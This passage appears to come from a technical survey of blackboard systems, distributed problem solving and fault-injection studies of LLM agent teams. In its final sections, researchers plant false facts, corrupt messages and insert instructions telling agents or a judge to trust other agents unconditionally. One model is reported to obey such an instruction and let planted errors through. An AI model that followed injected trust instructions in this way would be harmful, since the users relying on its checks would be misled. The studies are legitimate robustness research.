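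The most dangerous error appeared when the system tried to find the word after ARE. The grammar allowed 292 words, and a specialist called VERIFY compared them with the sound and rejected 277. The highest-rated of the remaining 15, at 85, was REDDY, the surname of one of the system's designers. The correct word, ANY, was rated 65. The two words covered almost the same quarter of a second, so they could not both be right. The system posted both ARE REDDY, rated 91, and ARE ANY, rated 86. If it had kept only the higher-rated reading, it would have lost the correct one.

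Neither REDDY nor ANY was rated highly enough for the scheduler to continue with it at once, so the scheduler switched to the other end of the sentence. The grammar and the sound there together suggested FEIGENBAUM before AND FELDMAN. FEIGENBAUM was rated 80, lower than REDDY, but the word was three times as long, and the scheduler favoured longer hypotheses.

Three candidates for the next word to the left were nearly tied. The phrase was rated 84 with BY in front and 83 with ABOUT or CITE. The difference came from the words that could precede each candidate. Only WHAT could precede ABOUT, and it matched the sound so badly that it was rated 10. The best candidate before CITE was THESE, rated 25. BY could follow ANY, which was already on the board with a rating of 65. After the system added ANY to the front of the phrase, it matched that word with the end of another phrase, ARE ANY, and merged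 the two phrases into a complete sentence rated 85.

ARE REDDY still had the higher rating, although it covered less than a quarter of the recording. The system discarded several dozen partial phrases that it could not extend into a better sentence, then returned to REDDY. The best word to follow it was CITED, which scored 60. BY could follow CITED, but the grammar then allowed only ANY, which now had to match a different stretch of sound and scored 30. With no promising tasks left, the system accepted the correct sentence.

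No step in the published trace overwrites REDDY or lowers the word's own rating. REDDY lost to ANY because the phrases built on REDDY got worse as they grew, while ANY fitted the words on both sides. Each specialist only had to judge how well one piece fitted another, without having to recognize that REDDY was wrong.

The specialists also had different kinds of knowledge. A wrong word that happened to sound right was no more likely than other wrong words to fit the grammar, so the acoustic and grammar checks were less likely to share a mistake than five copies of one language model would be. The specialists were not fully independent, however, because the acoustic checks all used the same division of the recording into labelled segments, and an error there could mislead several of them.

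### What the tests measured

In the final test, Hearsay-II interpreted 23 new sentences, averaging seven words, from one speaker who had already supplied 20 to 30 training sentences. The speaker used a close-talking microphone in a computer terminal room. The vocabulary had 1,011 words. Erman and colleagues report that the system got the meaning right in 91 percent of the sentences and every word right in 81 percent. Erman and Lesser give 90 and 73 percent for a slightly earlier version on 22 sentences. In tests this small, one sentence changes the result by more than four percentage points.

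Much of the system's accuracy came from its restrictive grammar. When the researchers replaced a grammar that allowed an average of 33 words at each point with one that allowed 46, errors in meaning rose from 9 to 26 percent.

The system's history is good evidence that a blackboard does not correct errors by itself. The first complete version, in January 1976, got more than 90 percent of sentences wrong with a vocabulary of only 250 words. The successful version later that year kept the framework but used a substantially different set of specialists.

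The order of work mattered too. In one experiment, the system got 29 percent of sentences wrong with the scheduler and 48 percent wrong with a procedure that ran every triggered specialist in turn. The scheduler also took less than half the processing time. In another experiment, the error rate was 33 percent when the system started from the most credible word sequences anywhere in the recording and 53 percent when it worked from left to right. These experiments used different versions of the system, so the percentages can't be compared with one another or with the final test, but each experiment isolates the effect of choosing well what to work on next.

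Another Carnegie Mellon system, HARPY, did better without a blackboard. Its developers compiled the vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation rules into one large network, and a simple program searched it for the path that best matched the sound. On the same task, HARPY had a 5 percent error rate in meaning and used about a third of the computation. Erman and colleagues attribute this mainly to the fact that HARPY could keep more alternatives open, had better rules for how words run together, and had been tuned more by its developers. Of these advantages, only the ability to keep more alternatives open came from the architecture.

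HWIM, a system from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, is less instructive. Its central control program called the specialists directly and selected the relevant data to pass them, much as a supervisor does. HWIM got the meaning wrong in 56 percent of sentences, but its grammar allowed an average of 196 words at each point, which made its task much harder.

### How it still went wrong

Erman and colleagues list three conditions for Hearsay-II to succeed, and it could fail on each of them. Some sequence of steps must lead to the correct sentence, that sentence must get the highest rating of all the complete sentences found, and the search must stay within its time and memory limits.

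The first pass found only about 75 percent of the words spoken. Predictions from the grammar could recover the others, as happened with ANY, but only if they started from a correct neighbouring phrase, and VERIFY could still reject the correct word. In some runs a specialist's error blocked the path from one correct phrase, but the system reached the answer from another. If the search stalled, a control program had the word specialist post candidates it had held back.

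The ratings were also unreliable, especially for small pieces. On average, a correct word ranked between fourth and fifth among the 20 or so wrong words that overlapped it. In earlier versions, specialists followed up interesting sounds and syllables as soon as they appeared, which did more harm than good because the ratings were too inaccurate to guide the search. The researchers changed the system to finish each of the lower levels before starting the next, and to choose which hypotheses to pursue only once it had sequences of several words. More searching could not help if the system still rated a wrong sentence above the right one.

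A wrong phrase could also dominate the search. Merging two phrases saved much work because the scheduler then put off tasks on competing hypotheses. About 80 percent of merged phrases were correct with the standard grammar, but only about 35 percent were correct with more complex grammars. The preference that defeated REDDY therefore led the system away from the correct words whenever the long, attractive phrase was wrong. The system might then run out of time before it returned to them, or it might discard them. Erman and colleagues call discarding the correct words "catastrophic" because nothing later in the run can undo it.

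Some of the errors were deliberate. To save time, one specialist checked only whether each pair of adjacent words was grammatical, which took less than 1 percent of the processing time of the full grammar. It let through some ungrammatical sequences, and another specialist then tested the few best sequences properly. A fast but fallible first check makes sense if a better one reliably follows it, but the second check can't restore a sequence that the first one rejected.

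### Directing attention

Hearsay-II split its control knowledge between a scheduler and a few specialists. The developers chose fixed settings for the scheduler by watching training runs, and the specialists adjusted how many hypotheses the others produced. Later researchers treated control as a separate problem. Barbara Hayes-Roth and Frederick Hayes-Roth built a model of planning whose blackboard had five separate areas, including one for decisions about how to allocate effort. Barbara Hayes-Roth's BB1, a framework developed at Stanford in the 1980s, gave control its own blackboard. Control specialists post decisions there about what to concentrate on and can revise them during the run. The system can therefore correct a mistaken focus as it would a mistaken word, although deliberating about control also takes time.

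Researchers also separated the general machinery from particular applications. *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (Nii, 1986) traces the history of the early designs. The second part of the survey, *Blackboard Application Systems, Blackboard Systems and a Knowledge Engineering Perspective*, distinguishes application systems, which have knowledge of one subject built in, from skeletal systems, to which a developer adds that knowledge. *The Evolution of Blackboard Control Architectures* (Carver and Lesser, 1994) surveys the ways of organizing control developed by then.

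A scheduler has to choose between specialists without having their expertise. In the usual solution, which Corkill describes in *Blackboard Systems* (1991), each specialist quickly estimates the quality of what it would contribute and the resources this would take. As in a vote weighted by confidence, a specialist that overrates its own work is chosen more often than it should be.

Corkill also explains why few developers adopted blackboards. Most had to write the underlying software from scratch, and hurried versions ran slowly. They also had to decide how to divide the knowledge, organize the board and control the work. So many choices could intimidate a newcomer, although developers could postpone many of them until they understood the application better. Entries needed a notation that every specialist could interpret, but a notation general enough for all of them could express less than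 one shared by only a few. Lee Erman, one of Hearsay-II's designers, suggested in 1989 that blackboards were worth the trouble only for complex problems, and that developers who had used one to understand a problem could often rebuild the application without it. HARPY had already shown that this could work well for speech with a restricted grammar.

### What a shared text file lacks

Corkill objects to calling any set of programs that share a database a blackboard system. A true one, on this account, also has closely interacting specialists and a separate control mechanism. The objection applies equally to a text file that several language-model agents read and edit. Agents can write ratings or sources into such a file, and modern blackboard teams add some of the missing machinery, but the file itself provides none of these parts of Hearsay-II:

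- Entries with a fixed level, label and position in time, so that software can tell when two of them are incompatible answers to the same question.
- Room for competing answers, which stay available until the evidence separates them or the system can show that they won't lead to a better result.
- A credibility rating on every entry, which a separate program recalculates when the entry changes.
- Links from each conclusion to its support, so that a correction can reach everything built on the corrected entry.
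- A "rejected" status that spreads along those links and triggers a search for replacements.
- Access to the labelled sound segments, so that a specialist can test a word against the recording and not just against another specialist's conclusion.
- Triggers that call up the relevant specialists when an entry appears or changes.
- A scheduler, separate from the specialists, that compares all the waiting tasks and can return to a neglected alternative.
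- A response to stalled progress, in which the system proposes candidates that it had held back.
- A stopping rule that checks whether any remaining competitor could still beat the best complete answer.

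## Early experiments with problem solvers that exchanged messages

Hearsay-II could reject a wrong word because every specialist could see the words around it on a single shared board. In an experiment published in 1980, two of the system's designers, Victor Lesser and Lee Erman, divided the work among several machines. Each machine had its own board, heard only part of the sentence, and relied on messages from the other machines for information about the rest.

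### A sentence split among three nodes

In *A Retrospective View of FA/C Distributed Problem Solving* (1991), Lesser recounts that the network had three machines, or nodes. Each ran a complete copy of Hearsay-II and received one continuous stretch of the recording. The stretches overlapped so that every word lay entirely within at least one of them. This was necessary because the specialist that compared words with the sound needed the whole word. Part of a word left too many candidates, even when the sound and the grammar were used together. A node therefore never proposed a word it had heard only in part.

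The nodes sent each other a small number of high-level results, such as a guess at a phrase, but no audio. Each node decided for itself what to work on and what to send.

The three nodes reached the same result as the single-machine version and were slightly faster. In further runs, the researchers made the communication channel unreliable, and the network still worked well despite the missing information.

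Lesser credits this robustness partly to the fact that no node had to wait for messages from the others. A node treated a phrase that arrived by message exactly like one it had found itself, and if the phrase never came, the node carried on with what it had. However, the experiment was a fairly mild test. The unreliable channel could lose a result on its way to another node, but the sound data behind it stayed in place, so the loss was much less serious than losing the only copy of a fact.

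The speedup was small for three copies of the program working at once, and the researchers found several reasons. Nodes often sent information that was irrelevant or late, and they repeated work that other nodes had already done. *Coordination in a Distributed Problem Solving Network* (Corkill and Lesser, 1984) describes nodes that had found a good answer for their own part of the problem but had no way to switch to other work, so they kept producing worse alternatives.

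### Working with results that may be wrong

In 1981 Lesser and Daniel Corkill presented this way of working as a general method, the "functionally accurate, cooperative" (FA/C) approach. The nodes exchange tentative partial results, some of which are wrong, and the network is supposed to converge on an acceptable answer.

They were reacting against the usual design of the time, which Lesser calls "completely-accurate/nearly-autonomous". Engineers divide the task so that each node has all the data it needs to solve its part correctly, with little or no contact with the others. This works when the task divides cleanly, but a division may split a phrase in a recording or a flight path on a map. The nodes would then have to send a great many messages, and spend much of their time waiting for one another, to guarantee that each had complete, accurate and current information.

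Under the FA/C approach, a node works with the data it has instead of waiting for more, sends out its provisional conclusions, and revises them when it receives something relevant. Nodes correct errors as part of their ordinary work, because a node also uses each result it receives to test its conclusions so far.

Lesser illustrates this with two nodes, A and B, that track aircraft by sound. Their regions overlap, and each has its own sensor. One aircraft flies from A's region into B's over ten time steps. A's sensor picks it up at times 1 to 3 but misses it at times 4 and 5. From times 4 to 7, the sensor picks up an echo of the aircraft, which looks like a second object. B's sensor detects the real aircraft from times 5 to 10.

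On its own, A gets this wrong. The interpretation that best fits its data combines the real signals from times 1 to 3 with the echo from times 4 to 7 and treats them all as one long echo. A has some reason to doubt this, because an echo needs a source and A can't find one. B correctly interprets its own stretch but is unsure, because it has detected the aircraft for only a short time.

B's partial track solves most of A's problem. A can extend the track backwards in time to the signals from times 1 to 3, assuming its own sensor missed the aircraft in between, and then separate those signals from the echo. B also helps to confirm that most of the remaining signals are an echo, since the two regions overlap there and the aircraft on B's track is the echo's missing source.

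Voting on finished answers or merging them could not have produced this result. Only A had evidence of where the aircraft had been at the start, so its answer was not simply worse than B's. A had to take its answer apart, keep the data and build a different answer from them.

The example also shows how much a node must be able to do to benefit from a message it receives. According to Lesser, it must keep competing interpretations and remember what information each result was based on, so that it can reconsider the result if that information proves invalid. It must also be able to use part of a message when the rest conflicts with its own data. A node that can do all this is more complicated than a program working alone and takes more resources to run. The editor at the end of the chain in the revenue example met none of these requirements.

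The method therefore suits only some problems. The parts of the task must depend on one another, or one node's results will not be relevant to another's work. Nodes must be able to reach tentative high-level conclusions from incomplete data, and those conclusions must limit the interpretations that other nodes can reasonably accept. If B's track had been compatible with every interpretation of A's data, sending it would not have helped A.

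### Distraction

The Hearsay-II network also showed how tentative results can do harm. Sometimes a node's data was so noisy that it could not find the right answer without help. Corkill and Lesser report that such a node often produced a wrong answer quickly and sent it to nodes that were working on better data. Those nodes then incorporated and extended the wrong answer instead of pursuing their own correct partial results, a problem the researchers called distraction.

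The worst-informed node's speed was part of the problem. Lesser describes it as having "weak constraints", meaning that its data ruled out few possibilities. Probably for that reason, it could settle on an answer while better-informed nodes were still eliminating alternatives. They received its answer before they had comparable results to check it against.

The receiving node's scheduler then made the problem worse. Since a node treated incoming phrases like its own, a highly rated phrase from outside could move to the front of the queue. The same policy had made the network robust against missing messages, because a node could use whatever arrived without depending on it. But the policy applied no extra caution to results whose evidence the node had never received.

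Splitting a search among nodes also leaves each node with less information for choosing its tasks, even when every node rates them sensibly. Lesser gives an example that begins with a single program choosing among four tasks, rated 90, 60, 50 and 40 for apparent usefulness. The program does the first task, and the result lowers the rating of the third from 50 to 40 and raises that of the fourth from 40 to 60. The fourth task turns out to be part of the solution.

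Now suppose that the task rated 90 belongs to one node, and the tasks rated 50 and 40 belong to another. Each node also has a task rated 95, which it does first. The second node then wrongly chooses the task rated 50 over the one rated 40, because it doesn't yet have the result of the task rated 90, which would have reversed their order. The first node could have prevented this by doing the task rated 90 first, since the second node needed that result more urgently. Lesser blames the distraction in the speech experiment partly on a lack of this kind of coordination.

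Despite the distraction, the three-node network reached the same result as the single machine, so the well-informed nodes evidently recovered. Lesser writes that in this kind of task, uncoordinated behaviour only delays a valid interpretation, though the delay can be serious if nodes are easily distracted and slow to detect that a path leads nowhere. Corkill and Lesser, however, warn that poor coordination can reduce accuracy as well as speed. Both can be right, because a node that has kept its own partial result can return to it if time allows, but a tracking system that must report an aircraft's position within seconds may have to send out the wrong answer.

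### Separating belief from importance

Further experiments with the speech system would have required major changes, so Lesser's group at the University of Massachusetts built the Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed. It simulated a network of nodes that used sound sensors to identify and track vehicles moving across a two-dimensional area. Each node was a complete blackboard system in the style of Hearsay-II. The researchers could change the sensors' accuracy, position and range, the specialists available to each node, and the rules for sending and accepting information.

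The researchers' first remedy for distraction was to split one rating into two. In the speech network, a single rating indicated how likely an incoming phrase was to be right and also determined how much effort the receiver would spend on it. In the testbed, each result kept its credibility rating, but a separate rating indicated how important it was to work on a goal, such as finding a vehicle of a certain type in a certain area. A node could then treat a report from another node as probably correct and still finish its own work first.

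The nodes could also send one another goals, which served as requests. In one arrangement, a node sent results only when another node had requested that kind of information, which made the messages more relevant and better timed. However, this also makes errors harder to catch, because a node with no sign of a mistake may not request the fact that would reveal it. This is why the trade ranking stayed hidden from the analyst in the revenue example.

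Each node had settings for how much to raise or lower its belief in information from particular nodes, how much weight to give their requests, and what to send to whom. The researchers could use these settings to make a node more self-directed or more responsive to others. A more self-directed node was harder to distract, but it made less use of good information from outside and so remained more uncertain about its own conclusions. Xie and colleagues' infection model leaves out this drawback because it tracks only false claims, while the testbed's designers also had to count the true reports that a distrustful node ignored.

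Fixed levels of trust helped when there was a lasting reason to trust a node more or less, such as an unusually broad view or error-prone sensors. But Lesser found that often nobody could tell in advance which node would have better information. A node might have excellent data on one vehicle and poor data on the next, so the right level of trust could change during the run.

### A supervisor that could not use what it saw

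The same settings could make the network a hierarchy or a group of equals. In the hierarchical version, the lower nodes interpreted their own sensor data and sent their most credible conclusions to a single higher node, which combined them and asked particular lower nodes for missing information. In the lateral version, the nodes communicated directly with one another.

The experiments did not clearly favour either arrangement, although the researchers had expected the hierarchy to perform better because its top node could compare conclusions from the whole area.

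Lesser suggests that the higher node lacked the reasoning ability to exploit its position. One example Lesser gives is a pair of reports, one tracking a vehicle from time 3 to time 5 and the other tracking a vehicle from time 6 to time 10. The speeds, positions and vehicle types all fit, so the reports probably describe one vehicle. But the testbed had no specialist that could join two tracks unless they shared at least one moment in time, so the higher node could receive both reports and fail to combine them. The nodes also lacked a good way to reason about competing explanations.

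This explanation came after the result, so the experiments do not show that a more capable supervisor would have performed best, but they are evidence against judging an architecture only by which node receives what information.

Corkill and Lesser also ruled out putting one node in charge of the entire network, because the network had to keep working, if less well, when part of it failed. They proposed an organizational structure that would set each node's general responsibilities and leave the detailed decisions to the node. A node could then adapt to new data and, to some extent, resist inappropriate instructions. If a supervisor became overloaded, the network might shift some of the supervisor's authority to the workers, add a level of management or abandon the hierarchy.

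### Stopping duplicate work

Overlapping sensors let the network catch mistakes, but they also led nodes to derive the same result twice. The researchers tried several ways to reduce this waste, including a fixed rule that gave one node priority for a type of goal and held the others back. This worked, but it could delay important results if the preferred node was busy or had poor data.

In a more ambitious method, a node that received a highly rated result stopped any work of its own that would lead to the same conclusion. Lesser points out that this is risky because the received result is only tentative. If the sender later loses confidence in it, the sender has to notify every node that stopped work because of it, or those nodes will continue to neglect the alternatives. An early mistake could then spread to other nodes and stop the work that might have exposed it.

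The sender may also find it hard to tell when to lower its confidence in a result. A result may lack confirmation because the supporting data have not arrived yet or because no node has processed them. Its rating should fall only if the support will never appear. The researchers built the method into a single-node version of the testbed but never evaluated it in a network, because they had not written the code for lowering belief in a result that could not be extended.

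Lesser therefore treats some duplicate work as useful. Having a second node look for an alternative can be worthwhile if the nodes have spare capacity or an important result is very uncertain.

### Contracts and shared plans

The Contract Net, which Reid Smith developed around 1980, dealt with the related question of which node should do a task. A node that has work to hand out, called the manager, announces the task to the others. Nodes that can do it send bids, and the manager awards the task to one of them, which reports back when it has finished. In one example, node 25 announces that it needs 1,024 data points put through a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. Bidders must have a particular piece of equipment and state when they could finish, and the announcement expires at a set time. Because all nodes use a common language for these messages, new nodes can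 join the network without a programmer linking them to the rest.

This protects against some kinds of loss. If no bid arrives, the manager can announce the task again, and if one node is overloaded, another can take the work. But the bids in this example concern equipment and speed, and nothing in the exchange tests whether the returned answer is right. A contractor with a faulty machine can bid accurately, finish on time and return a wrong answer. A manager could give the same task to two contractors and compare their answers, but it would need its own rules for when to do so and how to decide between them.

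In the vehicle testbed, the researchers went further and had nodes send each other their plans. In partial global planning, each node roughly forecasts which goals it expects to pursue, in what order, how long each will take and how good the result will probably be. Nodes exchange these forecasts, and a node that can work out how its plans fit with the others' can rearrange its work. It may produce a result early because another node needs it, skip work that another node is about to do, or hand a task to another node if it has too much work.

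Lesser reports that this led to much more coherent activity in the testbed. *Coherent Cooperation Among Communicating Problem Solvers* (Durfee, Lesser and Corkill, 1987) combined an organizational structure, a planner at each node and messages about the current state of the work. In its simulations, the combination was particularly worthwhile in the more complex situations, as one would expect, because planning itself takes time and messages. Lesser notes that the extra work may not be worthwhile when the nodes' problems have little to do with one another.

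Planning together also took more resources as the network grew. With thirteen nodes, exchanging plans between every pair of nodes was no longer feasible, so top-level nodes had to compute the plans for those below. The nodes also had to be reasonably predictable. A node that drops its plan whenever it finds something interesting may do better work locally, but the others can't use its forecasts unless it keeps sending new ones.

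The planners tolerated some inconsistency. A node did not announce every small delay, and two nodes might work from incompatible plans for a while because one had out-of-date information. According to Lesser, the planners generally corrected the resulting bad decisions quickly.

In planning, the system assumed that a goal was less likely to be correct if it did not interact with any other node's goals. This is a sensible rule of thumb, since a real vehicle crossing the area should leave traces in several places. But it counts against a node that is the only one to have seen something real, like the market agent with its ranking.

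Most of this evidence comes from interpreting sensor data, where nodes can compare overlapping views of the same world. Lesser's group also tried the FA/C approach on two resource-sharing problems. In one, nodes responsible for different forest regions lent each other bulldozers to fight fires. In the other, nodes looked for ways to restore broken connections in a long-distance communications network. Lesser judges that exchanging tentative solutions was effective in both. Unlike in the tracking task, there were not always enough resources to satisfy every demand. When there weren't, the nodes had to recognize that no complete solution existed while they were still looking for one.

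### Faults that keep coming back

Agreement between overlapping results works best against intermittent errors. *Design of a Knowledge-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis System* (Hudlicka and Lesser, 1984) identifies two situations in which it isn't enough. If a sensor permanently distorts its data, the network may keep correcting the resulting errors without ever detecting their cause. If there is no second source or route, there is nothing to compare, and when the only channel between two nodes fails, cooperation can't restore it.

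They therefore designed a component to monitor the network for behavior that broke certain expectations: a vehicle should not move impossibly fast, the network's confidence in its results should grow with time, a node in an area full of signals should not be idle, and predictions made from partial results should come true. Fault-tolerant computers usually ran several copies of a system and let them vote, but they thought this would take too many resources here.

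One of the faults on their list would be easy to miss in any team that passes messages. Node 1 sends its results to node 2 as it should, and the channel delivers all of them. But node 2's settings do not include node 1 among the accepted senders, so node 2 ignores the results and does not detect that anything is missing.

The design catches this by counting rejected messages. Suppose a node may reject up to 50 percent of the messages it receives before the monitor responds. Above that threshold, the component takes one of the rejected messages and works backwards through the steps that should have led to its acceptance, checking each against the node's records, until it reaches a step that went as expected. The fault lies where events departed from the intended course. Hudlicka and Lesser preferred this method to a catalogue of symptoms and their causes, which would be faster but would miss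 any failure its developers had not foreseen.

Later work in the group applied a similar idea to the conclusions themselves. In the testbed, a credibility rating could show that a result was doubtful but not why. Norman Carver and Lesser's RESUN system recorded which part of each hypothesis's evidence was uncertain, and a planner chose the next step to resolve one of those uncertainties. DRESUN extended this to several nodes. Each node kept a list of the conditions that the whole network had to satisfy before it could stop, including any that no node had yet checked. Lecture slides from the group, *Some Important Digressions in Local Agent Control*, describe DRESUN's purpose as "focused communication to resolve inconsistent agent beliefs". A node in A's position, with an echo that had no source, could ask its neighbour for a possible source instead of sending its best guess and waiting for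 an objection.

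## Experiments with lost and damaged information

Newer experiments on teams of language-model agents are harsher than the test of the distributed speech system because researchers choose which message to remove or damage, often the one with the decisive evidence.

### Breaking messages at chosen points

Zhou and colleagues built three teams in AutoGen. The sequential workflow is the chain of planner, worker, verifier and deciding agent. In the hierarchical workflow, a supervisor delegates to a worker, checks the returned evidence and decides. The flat workflow keeps the sequential chain but also sends the worker's evidence directly to the deciding agent.

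Each team ran with three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B) on 100 tasks. The tasks came from five sets: shopping on a website, looking things up on an administration site, answering questions about a forum, fixing real software, and office work. Including follow-up tests, the study covers more than 29,000 runs.

The researchers marked four points at which a message could go wrong:

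- I1 is the initial task. They left it alone, because damaging it could stop the team from starting at all.
- I2 is the request that tells the worker or a tool what to do.
- I3 is the observation that comes back from a tool or website.
- I4 is the handoff of finished evidence to the verifier or supervisor.

The main experiment used six faults. One was an undelivered request at I2, and the other five occurred at I4, where the evidence never arrived, arrived late, was replaced by an old message, changed in meaning or lost some required fields. Additional runs tested faults at I3. The injector changed only the messages, not the models' reasoning.

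In the main experiment, 15,882 faults reached their targets. The flat workflow still completed 53.0 percent of its tasks, compared with 3.3 percent for the sequential workflow and 3.2 percent for the hierarchical. The choice of model mattered much less than the choice of workflow. In 1,408 cases that all the combinations shared, switching to another model fixed at most 4.5 percent of failed runs, while switching to the flat workflow fixed 19 to 27 percent.

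### Why a second route helped

The flat workflow did better because the injector put no faults in its direct branch. This branch carries the original evidence from the worker to the deciding agent, so the deciding agent still had an intact copy when the evidence failed to reach the verifier.

The results by stage support this explanation. When evidence was not delivered at I4, the flat workflow's success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than the sequential workflow's. Switching from sequential to flat turned 584 failures into successes and no successes into failures. When the message went missing at I2 or I3, the difference was less than 0.7 points, because the worker had not yet produced the evidence and both workflows depended on the same missing message.

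The 53 percent figure therefore depends heavily on where the researchers put the faults, because five of the six were at the one handoff that the extra branch bypasses. If undelivered messages were spread evenly over I2, I3 and I4, the flat workflow's advantage would average about 22 points.

Extra routes can reduce the loss of information only up to a point. Suppose a worker loses 5 percent of its findings before sending the rest to the deciding agent along every available route, and each route independently loses 10 percent. With one route, the deciding agent misses 14.5 percent of the findings. With two it misses 6 percent, and with three 5.1 percent. Adding more routes can't bring the figure below 5 percent, because the first loss happens before the findings are sent.

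Going back to the source is another alternative route, and it can work where a second copy can't. On the administration site, the worker looked things up in a loop, so it could fetch more data after an observation was lost at I3. Zhou and colleagues traced 110 such runs of the sequential and hierarchical workflows with the DeepSeek model. The worker later received another table of data in 82 runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs in which it received no further table all failed. When the loss came at I4, the loop had already ended, there were no further lookups, and all 110 runs failed. In the forum, software and office tasks, the teams never went back for missing evidence, and no run recovered from a message lost at I2 or I3.

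The study offers no direct evidence about blackboards, because no team used one. A board resembles the direct branch in that an agent that misses a colleague's report can still read the original entry. But the branch was a separate message that the injector left intact, whereas all readers of a board depend on the same entry. If a worker's finding never reaches the board, every reader is in the position of the flat team after a fault at I2. A fair test would have to damage posts on their way to the board and, separately, what individual agents read from it, because a failed post would probably harm every agent and a failed read just one.

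The word "flat" also doesn't imply a blackboard. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) compared a flat team and a hierarchical team that used the same blackboard, workers and models. The hierarchical manager saw more of the blackboard because it reviewed all of it after every step, while the flat team's manager reviewed only the latest worker's output.

### Incomplete messages and silent failures

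Undelivered evidence did great damage in the chain and the hierarchy, but it was easy to notice. Zhou and colleagues examined 8,335 failed runs with complete records of whether the system had detected anything, and 20.7 percent had failed silently. The rate depended on the fault:

- When required fields were missing from the evidence, 76.2 percent of failures were silent.
- When the meaning had changed, 26.3 percent were silent.
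- When an old message replaced the current one, 10.0 percent were silent.
- When a request at I2 never arrived, 2.3 percent were silent.
- When the final evidence never arrived or missed its deadline, none were.

In one forum task, for example, the injector removed three required pieces of evidence, and the verifier accepted the rest without objection. The team gave the expected answer, but the run counted as a failure because the task also required supporting evidence.

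This strict scoring makes sense if someone has to rely on the answer, but it also affects the main results. In tasks scored this way, a chain that loses its only message of evidence fails almost by definition, even if a model could have guessed the answer. The chain and the hierarchy, which succeeded about 3 percent of the time, also had no way to recover at that handoff because they did not resend missing messages. Zhou and colleagues tested that repair separately.

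The second route was less reliable when a damaged message arrived than when no message arrived. At I4, the flat workflow's advantage over the sequential one was 66.5 points when evidence was undelivered, but only 42.3 points when its meaning was changed. The table shows how often the flat workflow still failed in four of the task sets.

| Task set | Changed meaning | Missing fields |
|---|---|---|
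| Shopping | 99.6% | 53.0% |
| Forum | 66.7% | 97.7% |
| Software | 3.1% | 100.0% |
| Office work | 33.3% | 100.0% |

In all these runs, the direct branch carried an intact copy. If the other message is lost, the deciding agent has only the good version to work from, but if it arrives damaged, the agent has to notice that the two versions differ and choose the right one. The scoring rules probably matter too. The forum, software and office tasks required explicit evidence for the final decision, so missing fields were especially harmful. In the shopping tasks, the team might already have taken the right action on the website before the altered evidence spoiled the final acceptance.

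As a result, the extra branch removed mostly the failures that were easy to see. In a matched comparison, the sequential workflow failed in 94.6 percent of runs and the flat workflow in 32.1 percent, but silent failures hardly changed, at 17.6 percent of all sequential runs and 16.6 percent of flat ones. Their share of failures therefore rose from less than a fifth to more than half, so a developer who adds a second route should expect far fewer failures but less warning of those that remain.

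The network itself was less likely to alter the content of messages. In a separate set of 3,600 runs, Zhou and colleagues disturbed the network connections that carried the messages. More than a third of these disturbances had no recorded effect on what the agents received. Delays made messages late or caused timeouts, but corrupted network packets never led an agent to accept corrupted text. Ordinary network software already checks for that kind of damage, but it can't check whether a well-formed message still contains what the next agent needs.

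### A shared pool under fifteen kinds of fault

Jia and colleagues tested a system with a common store, MetaGPT, whose agents share a message pool and work in a fixed pipeline. They planted 15 kinds of fault in MetaGPT, in CAMEL's two-agent dialogue, and in Table-Critic, which answers questions about tables. In Table-Critic, one agent generates an answer and another judges it. If the judge finds a mistake, a cycle of criticism and revision begins.

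The faults included unworkable plans, missing memory, invented facts, malformed tool requests, contradictory instructions and floods of duplicate messages. The researchers introduced them by changing prompts, rewriting agents' outputs or redirecting messages. They ran each system with GPT-5 and the weaker DeepSeek-V3, both since superseded.

Their robustness score is the number of tasks that a system completes under a fault, divided by the number it completes without one:

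RS = tasks completed with the fault / tasks completed without a fault

If a system normally solves 100 tasks and still solves 80 when it has a fault, its score is 80 percent. This roughly adjusts for differences in ability between systems.

When the injector removed critical information, such as an essential constraint in a plan, MetaGPT scored above 90 percent and CAMEL about 67 percent. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to MetaGPT's shared pool, where an agent that received an incomplete plan could find the missing constraint in an earlier document. CAMEL had no common store. The pool gave information an alternative route to the agent, much as the direct branch did in the flat workflow.

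The pool had the same limit. It could restore a detail that one agent's plan had dropped, but only if the user's original request had included it. When the researchers made that request vague or contradictory, MetaGPT's score fell to 13.7 percent or less.

The pool also gave little protection against false information. When the injector replaced correct facts with plausible but wrong ones, MetaGPT scored 45 percent with GPT-5 and 23 percent with DeepSeek-V3. The original task was still in the pool, but the agents had to compare it with what they received, and Jia and colleagues found that GPT-5 was better at this.

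In another test, the researchers changed the agents' instructions to make them trust everything another agent sent. MetaGPT's and CAMEL's scores both fell to zero. An agent with this instruction has no reason to consult the pool, no matter how much correct information the pool holds.

These comparisons within MetaGPT are the study's best evidence for separating the effects of lost and false information, because the system and its tasks stay the same. However, removing one constraint and falsifying one fact may not be equally severe, and the trust instruction stops the agents from checking information as well as exposing them to errors.

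### When a checker obeys the wrong instruction

Because MetaGPT works as a pipeline, one planning error could halt its whole workflow. When plans contained circular dependencies or referred to tools that did not exist, it scored 56 percent with GPT-5 and 44 percent with DeepSeek-V3. Table-Critic scored above 89 percent with both models under planning faults, because its judge could reject bad work and start a revision.

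Table-Critic also did better when the injector gave one agent two conflicting roles, scoring 79 percent with GPT-5 and 91 percent with DeepSeek-V3, against 24 to 32 percent for MetaGPT. It still scored only 17 to 41 percent when requests were contradictory or vague. A judge can compare an answer with the request, but that helps little if the request itself is wrong.

The largest reversal between the two models came when the researchers told the judge to trust the generator unconditionally and then planted mistakes in the generator's reasoning. The stronger model, GPT-5, scored 6 percent, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 71 percent. GPT-5 obeyed the instruction and let the mistakes through, whereas DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and checked the work.

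GPT-5 handled planted falsehoods in MetaGPT better when nobody had told it to stop checking, so weaker models are not necessarily better judges. The result shows that a checker is only as reliable as its instructions, and that a bad instruction can do more harm when the model follows instructions well. The same applies to a supervisor that passes on a false figure as part of an assignment, as in the revenue example.

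### Does the pool explain the difference?

The gap of about 25 points between MetaGPT and CAMEL is weaker evidence for shared stores than it looks, because the systems did different tasks. MetaGPT wrote short programs, CAMEL shopped on a simulated website, and Table-Critic answered questions about tables. A missing constraint may be easier to recover in programming, where the problem statement contains everything needed, than in shopping, where the agent has to find products as it goes.

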